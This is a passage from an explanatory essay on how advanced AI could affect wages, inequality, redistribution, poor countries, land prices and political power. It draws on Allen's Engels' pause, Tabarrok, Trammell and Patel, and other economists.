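|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21.3% | −9.2% | 10.3% |
| 3% | +32.4% | +9.7% | 8.3% |
| 6% | +37.2% | +18.3% | 7.5% |
| As much as anyone wants | +43.3% | +30.1% | 6.5% |

AI is equally capable in every row. When companies can add machines easily, competition between their owners keeps profits down and workers gain. When they can't, the average wage falls. The shortages of chips and transformers are therefore a reason to expect more inequality as well as slower growth, at least for a few years.

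Faster robot production would help workers for the same reason, as long as the economy still needed some human labor. In this model it does, because AI never takes over physical work.

### Engels' pause

Britain may have gone through a slow build-out of this kind during the Industrial Revolution. In 1845 Friedrich Engels described factory owners growing rich while their workers stayed poor. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named the period after him and estimated that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12%. Over the next sixty years, by the same estimates, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

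Allen, an economic historian, explains both periods by the supply of capital. New inventions raised the demand for machines, factories and housing in the growing towns, all of which were scarce. The rate of profit rose from about 10% to more than 20% a year. Workers on average saved nothing, but capitalists invested part of their profits, and by the middle of the century the country had enough capital to make full use of the inventions. After that, wages rose along with productivity. Cheap American grain also helped workers after 1870, but Allen's model reproduces the rise in wages without it.

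Rapid population growth made the pause worse, because every new worker needed tools and housing. When Allen ran his model with a constant population, wages hardly lagged behind output.

Other historians dispute the figures. The estimates below all cover 1780 to 1840.

| Measure | Source | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | Allen | +46% |
| Output per worker | Newer data used by Crafts | +38% |
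| Real wages | Allen | +12% |
| Real wages | Humphries and Weisdorf | +35% |
| Real wages | Clark | +46.5% |

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, prefers low estimates of wages but still finds that labour's share of national income barely changed, from 57% in 1780 to 59% in 1840. Profits took a larger share, but at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22% in 1770 to 8.5% in 1860.

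Real wages can grow slowly while labour's share of income holds steady, because the two are measured with different prices. British factories were making cotton cloth and other goods far more cheaply. Between 1780 and 1840, wages rose by about 44% relative to the prices of everything Britain produced, but by only about 21% relative to the prices of what workers bought, which included a lot of food. Modern workers could have the same problem if AI made software and legal advice nearly free but did little to lower rents.

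The pause in living standards was probably real, though milder than Allen suggests, and the evidence that income shifted from workers to capitalists is weak. Crafts adds that productivity grew by less than 0.4% a year before 1830, which makes the period a poor test of the effects of very fast automation.

Even when labour's share of income held steady, some workers lost most of their pay. Mechanical spinning at first made yarn cheap and created work for handloom weavers, whose weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805. Then power looms spread, and by 1830 the weavers' pay was back to 75 pence. Britain had 240,000 handloom weavers in 1820 and 43,000 in 1850.

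An AI version of Engels' pause could be much shorter if robots built new machines quickly. But the number of AI workers would also grow much faster than the population did in the nineteenth century, and they too would need equipment. The recovery in wages after 1840 depended on machines needing people to run them, which might not be true next time.

### How much redistribution would workers need?

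Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, thinks the problem is smaller than it looks. In Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), he asks what it would take to keep workers' total income where it would have been without AI. He assumes that output per person would otherwise grow by 2% a year and that workers would get 60% of it. After ten years, the transfer they need, as a share of GDP, is

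transfer = 60% × (1.02 ÷ (1 + g))¹⁰ − labour share

where g is the growth rate with AI. If the answer is negative, workers need no transfer.

| View | Growth a year | Labour share after ten years | Labour share that would leave total pay unchanged | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic pessimist | 2.1% | 56.6% | 59% | 2.7% of GDP |
| Economic optimist | 4.1% | 51.4% | 49% | None |
| Technological optimist | 10% | 22.9% | 28% | 5.3% of GDP |

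In the last row, workers get less than a quarter of national income, yet a transfer of about 5% of GDP would make up their loss, because the economy is more than twice as large as it would have been.

The key assumption is that rapid growth comes with the job losses. AI that replaced workers but added little growth could be harder on them than AI that added a lot. If the labour share fell to 22.9% but growth reached only 5% a year, the same formula gives a transfer of 22% of GDP. Korinek and colleagues found a similarly bad case in their own model, in which AI replaced people without making the work much more productive and capital was slow to expand. GDP rose by 7.2%, and compensating cognitive workers would use up 84% of the gain.

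Tabarrok's calculation also measures compensation for workers, which is a different goal from equality. In the technological optimist's case, after paying for the transfer, owners of capital would still have nearly four times the income they would have had without AI, while workers would have no more than before.

In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, Tabarrok (2026) responds to the worry about unprecedented transfers by arguing that many workers would not have to retrain, because over ten years older accountants would retire and young people would choose nursing instead. Governments could also replace taxes on wages with taxes on consumption, which shareholders pay too. If labour's share of income were 45%, shifting taxes worth 5% of GDP from wages to consumption would save workers 2.75% of GDP.

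A payroll tax cut would help people who still had jobs, but not people without wages. The tax would also bring in less as labour's share of income fell. A 10% tax on all pay raises 6% of GDP when the labour share is 60%, but only 2.3% when it is 22.9%. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that revenue from taxes on labour may shrink just when governments most need money to redistribute.

Tabarrok cites Britain's compensation to slave owners after abolition, which cost about 5% of GDP, as a precedent for large payments. It shows that a government could raise the money. But the money went to people with influence in Parliament, and the people they had enslaved received nothing.

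### If machines could replace everyone

Additional machines have usually raised wages. A hammer needs a worker to use it, so when the rich buy more hammers, each hammer earns less and workers become more valuable. Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that this is why the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong to claim that inherited wealth has tended to produce ever-growing inequality. They think he will be right in future, once robots can replace the workers.

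Their key assumption is that AI will eventually replace labour in everything that matters to the economy. Nearly all income would then go to owners of capital, and capital is very unequally distributed. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. The highest income figure on record for any country is South Africa's 0.63. A quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and many others own little except a house, which can't be used to build robots.

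The gap could then keep growing. Suppose two heirs each start with $1 million and capital earns 20% a year. If one reinvests 90% of the income and the other reinvests half, after 30 years the first has about $143 million and the second about $17 million. A person who started with nothing and could not earn a wage would still have nothing. The rich may also get better returns, because the fastest-growing companies often sell shares only to large investors.

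Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steep tax on capital, agreed between countries, could prevent extreme inequality. They admit that the tax would slow growth and that owners would try to escape it. An investor who sends all new investment abroad needs about a decade to have twice as much there as at home if capital earns 5% a year, but would need less than a year if it earned 100%.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) doubts that labour's share would ever reach zero. He says this would happen only if people were no better suited than machines to any task, or if building more capital stayed profitable forever, however much there already was. He finds the second case hard to believe, partly because fast progress makes machines obsolete. A $100,000 robot that loses 10% of its value a year through wear must earn $15,000 a year to cover that loss and a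 5% return. If better robots cut its value by 40% a year, it must earn $45,000. Capital's share might therefore rise to 60 or 70% and stop there. As long as workers still mattered to production, a tax on capital would hurt them too, because companies would buy fewer machines and wages would be lower.

In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell notes that much the same worries would apply if the typical person's wages were a tiny part of the economy, even if labour's total share were not zero. For example, a few famous singers could earn most of the world's wages. That seems right, so whether labour's share falls to exactly zero matters less than it first appears. Albrecht's point about taxes matters more for the next decade or two, when most production will probably still need people.

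Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare the main redistribution proposals, including taxes on robots, computing, land and wealth. They argue that income flows towards whichever essential input grows most slowly. While AI is only a tool, that input is human work, so workers keep a large share of income. If AI could do every essential task, the slowest-growing input would be computing hardware and robots, and their share would move towards 100%. They therefore favour policies that give everyone part of that income. One is universal basic capital, in which each person owns some of the machines or shares in them. Another is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, if taxes on capital fund it and it rises with capital income.

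Alaska already does something similar on a small scale. The state invests part of its oil revenue and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. In an economy that produced $100,000 per person and paid 80% of it to capital, a 25% tax on capital income would raise $20,000 per person, if the tax did not drive investment away.

Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, complains that people who argue about AI and the economy often leave their key assumptions unstated. The disagreements here come mostly from these:

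| View | Key assumption | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues: total pay holds steady in the extreme case | AI affects only cognitive work, and companies can add capital fairly easily | Robots may improve, and chips and power equipment are scarce |
| Tabarrok: modest transfers are enough | Large job losses come with very fast growth | AI could replace workers without raising output much |
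| Trammell and Patel: capital takes nearly everything | Machines can eventually replace labour throughout the economy | Some work may always need a person |
| Albrecht: labour keeps a share | More capital eventually stops being worth building | Robots that build robots could keep it profitable for a long time |
| Growiec and colleagues: spread the income from capital | Computing and robots become the scarcest essential inputs | Land or energy could be scarcer |

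### Poor countries

Cheap solar panels, $40 HIV injections and perhaps an AI doctor on a phone can improve life in a poor country. Raising its income towards that of a rich one is harder, because the route that made several East Asian countries rich may close. They started by exporting clothes, toys and electronics made with cheap labour, then moved on to more profitable products.

Robots could disrupt this even if they cost more than the lowest-paid workers. If the $30,000 robot in Binder's example lasted five years and worked 8,000 hours a year, it would cost 75 cents an hour, before repairs, electricity and computing. The minimum wage for garment workers in Bangladesh is about 50 cents an hour. But an American factory that now pays people $30 an hour could use the same robots, so Bangladesh would lose nearly all of its cost advantage. Shipping, tariffs and quick delivery would then favour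 the American factory. This is unlikely to happen to clothing first, because the robot would have to sew as well as a person, and soft cloth is difficult for robots to handle.

Trammell and Patel expect that under full automation, poor countries would catch up with rich ones more slowly or not at all. They argue that poor countries can catch up now because they have plenty of labour that new equipment can make much more productive, and that they would lose this advantage. Income differences between countries would then roughly follow how much capital per person each country started with. Minerals and sunshine would help a few countries, but payments for natural resources are only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own much of what poor countries have.

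Foreign investors could still build robot factories in poor countries. A factory in Ghana that earned $100 million a year for owners in California would add that amount to Ghana's GDP, but Ghanaians would get only what their government collected in tax, which at a 20% rate would be $20 million. If a neighbouring country charged 5%, the owners might build the next factory there, since they would no longer need to choose a country for its skilled workers.

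Recent work by international organisations also suggests that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. In 2024 economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated that AI would affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 26% in low-income countries. Poor countries therefore have a smaller share of jobs at risk in the short run, but also less work that AI could improve. A later IMF paper, *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti and colleagues, 2025), estimated that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. The United Nations Development Programme warned in *The Next Great Divergence* (2025) that AI could reverse decades of narrowing gaps between countries. Even if AI reaches poor countries quickly, they may use it less heavily than rich ones, as they have tended to do with earlier technologies.

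Over the next decade or so, people in poor countries would most likely get better medicine, advice and electricity, while average incomes in rich countries pulled further ahead. The income gap would narrow only if poor countries found new exports or came to own part of the new capital. Sharing ownership would need far more goodwill and money from outside than sharing cheap technology, which already needs some, as the late arrival of COVID-19 vaccines in poor countries showed.

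### Land and positional goods

If 100 families want to live on a beach with room for ten houses, the ten that bid most will get the houses. Tripling everyone's income would roughly triple the prices, and the same ten families would still live there. If shareholders' incomes rose tenfold and teachers' incomes doubled, a shareholder would outbid a teacher who could once have afforded a house there. For goods like these, how much money a person has relative to others matters more than the amount itself, so growth can't make up for inequality.

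Not all land would become expensive. Trammell and Patel point out that the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. City land costs more mainly because it is near other people, jobs and schools. If fewer people had to live near work, some of that advantage might spread to other places. Governments could also allow more homes in popular places.

Taxing land has one clear advantage over taxing robots: nobody can move land abroad or respond by making less of it. But a tax can't take more than the land earns, and land and other natural resources together receive no more than about 5% of income. Taking all of that would not quite pay for the transfer of 5.3% of GDP in Tabarrok's fastest-growth case. The tax could raise more if robot factories and solar farms made land scarcer.

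### Political power

These taxes and dividends require a government that wants to share the gains. Binder warns that automation could remove one of its reasons to do so. Governments have always needed their people as taxpayers and soldiers, which gave the people some power over them. Rulers who live off oil revenue can already ignore their citizens, and a state with robot factories and a robot army could do the same. Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that if elites no longer depended on workers, they would have little reason to pay for public schools or a basic income.

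Norway's experience suggests that this outcome is avoidable. It has a lot of oil, but remains a democracy and saves much of the revenue in a public fund. However, it was a stable democracy before it found the oil, so countries would probably need strong institutions before automation. Trammell and Patel also think democracy could survive. They compare workers' loss of economic power to the loss of physical work, after which people had to go to the gym to stay fit. But unlike exercise, keeping a government accountable takes many people and some way to force it to listen.

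Competition between countries could make it harder to reduce inequality. In an interview, Forethought asked Trammell whether autocracies might grow faster than democracies. Binder calculates that an automated economy grows faster when people consume less, and a dictator can impose lower consumption more easily than an elected government can.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour democracy and peace in the way he expected it to favour health. In January 2026, he wrote that it was deeply unclear whether political systems were mature enough for the power AI would bring. He has since said that growth will be easy but that distributing wealth and protecting political freedom will be hard, according to The Korea Times' *Growth is really easy; it's the distribution that's hard* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that he is "somewhat uncomfortable"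 with how much power companies like his own have gained, almost by accident.

Cheap, open AI could instead reduce inequality. If anyone can download a capable model, no single company or government can cut people off from it, and competition pushes down the price. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, argued in 2024 that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies, though Meta also stood to gain from weakening its rivals. A small newspaper could use such a model to search thousands of public contracts for corruption, and a tenants' group could get legal help it couldn't otherwise afford. But the police could use the same model to read everyone's messages, and a criminal could use it to plan an attack.

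Carvalho thinks the concentration of economic power depends on how cheaply rivals can catch up with the leading AI companies. Open models make catching up cheaper, but running them still takes chips and electricity. A thousand people each running a free model on one laptop would have much less economic power than a company running a million copies of the same model in its own data centres.
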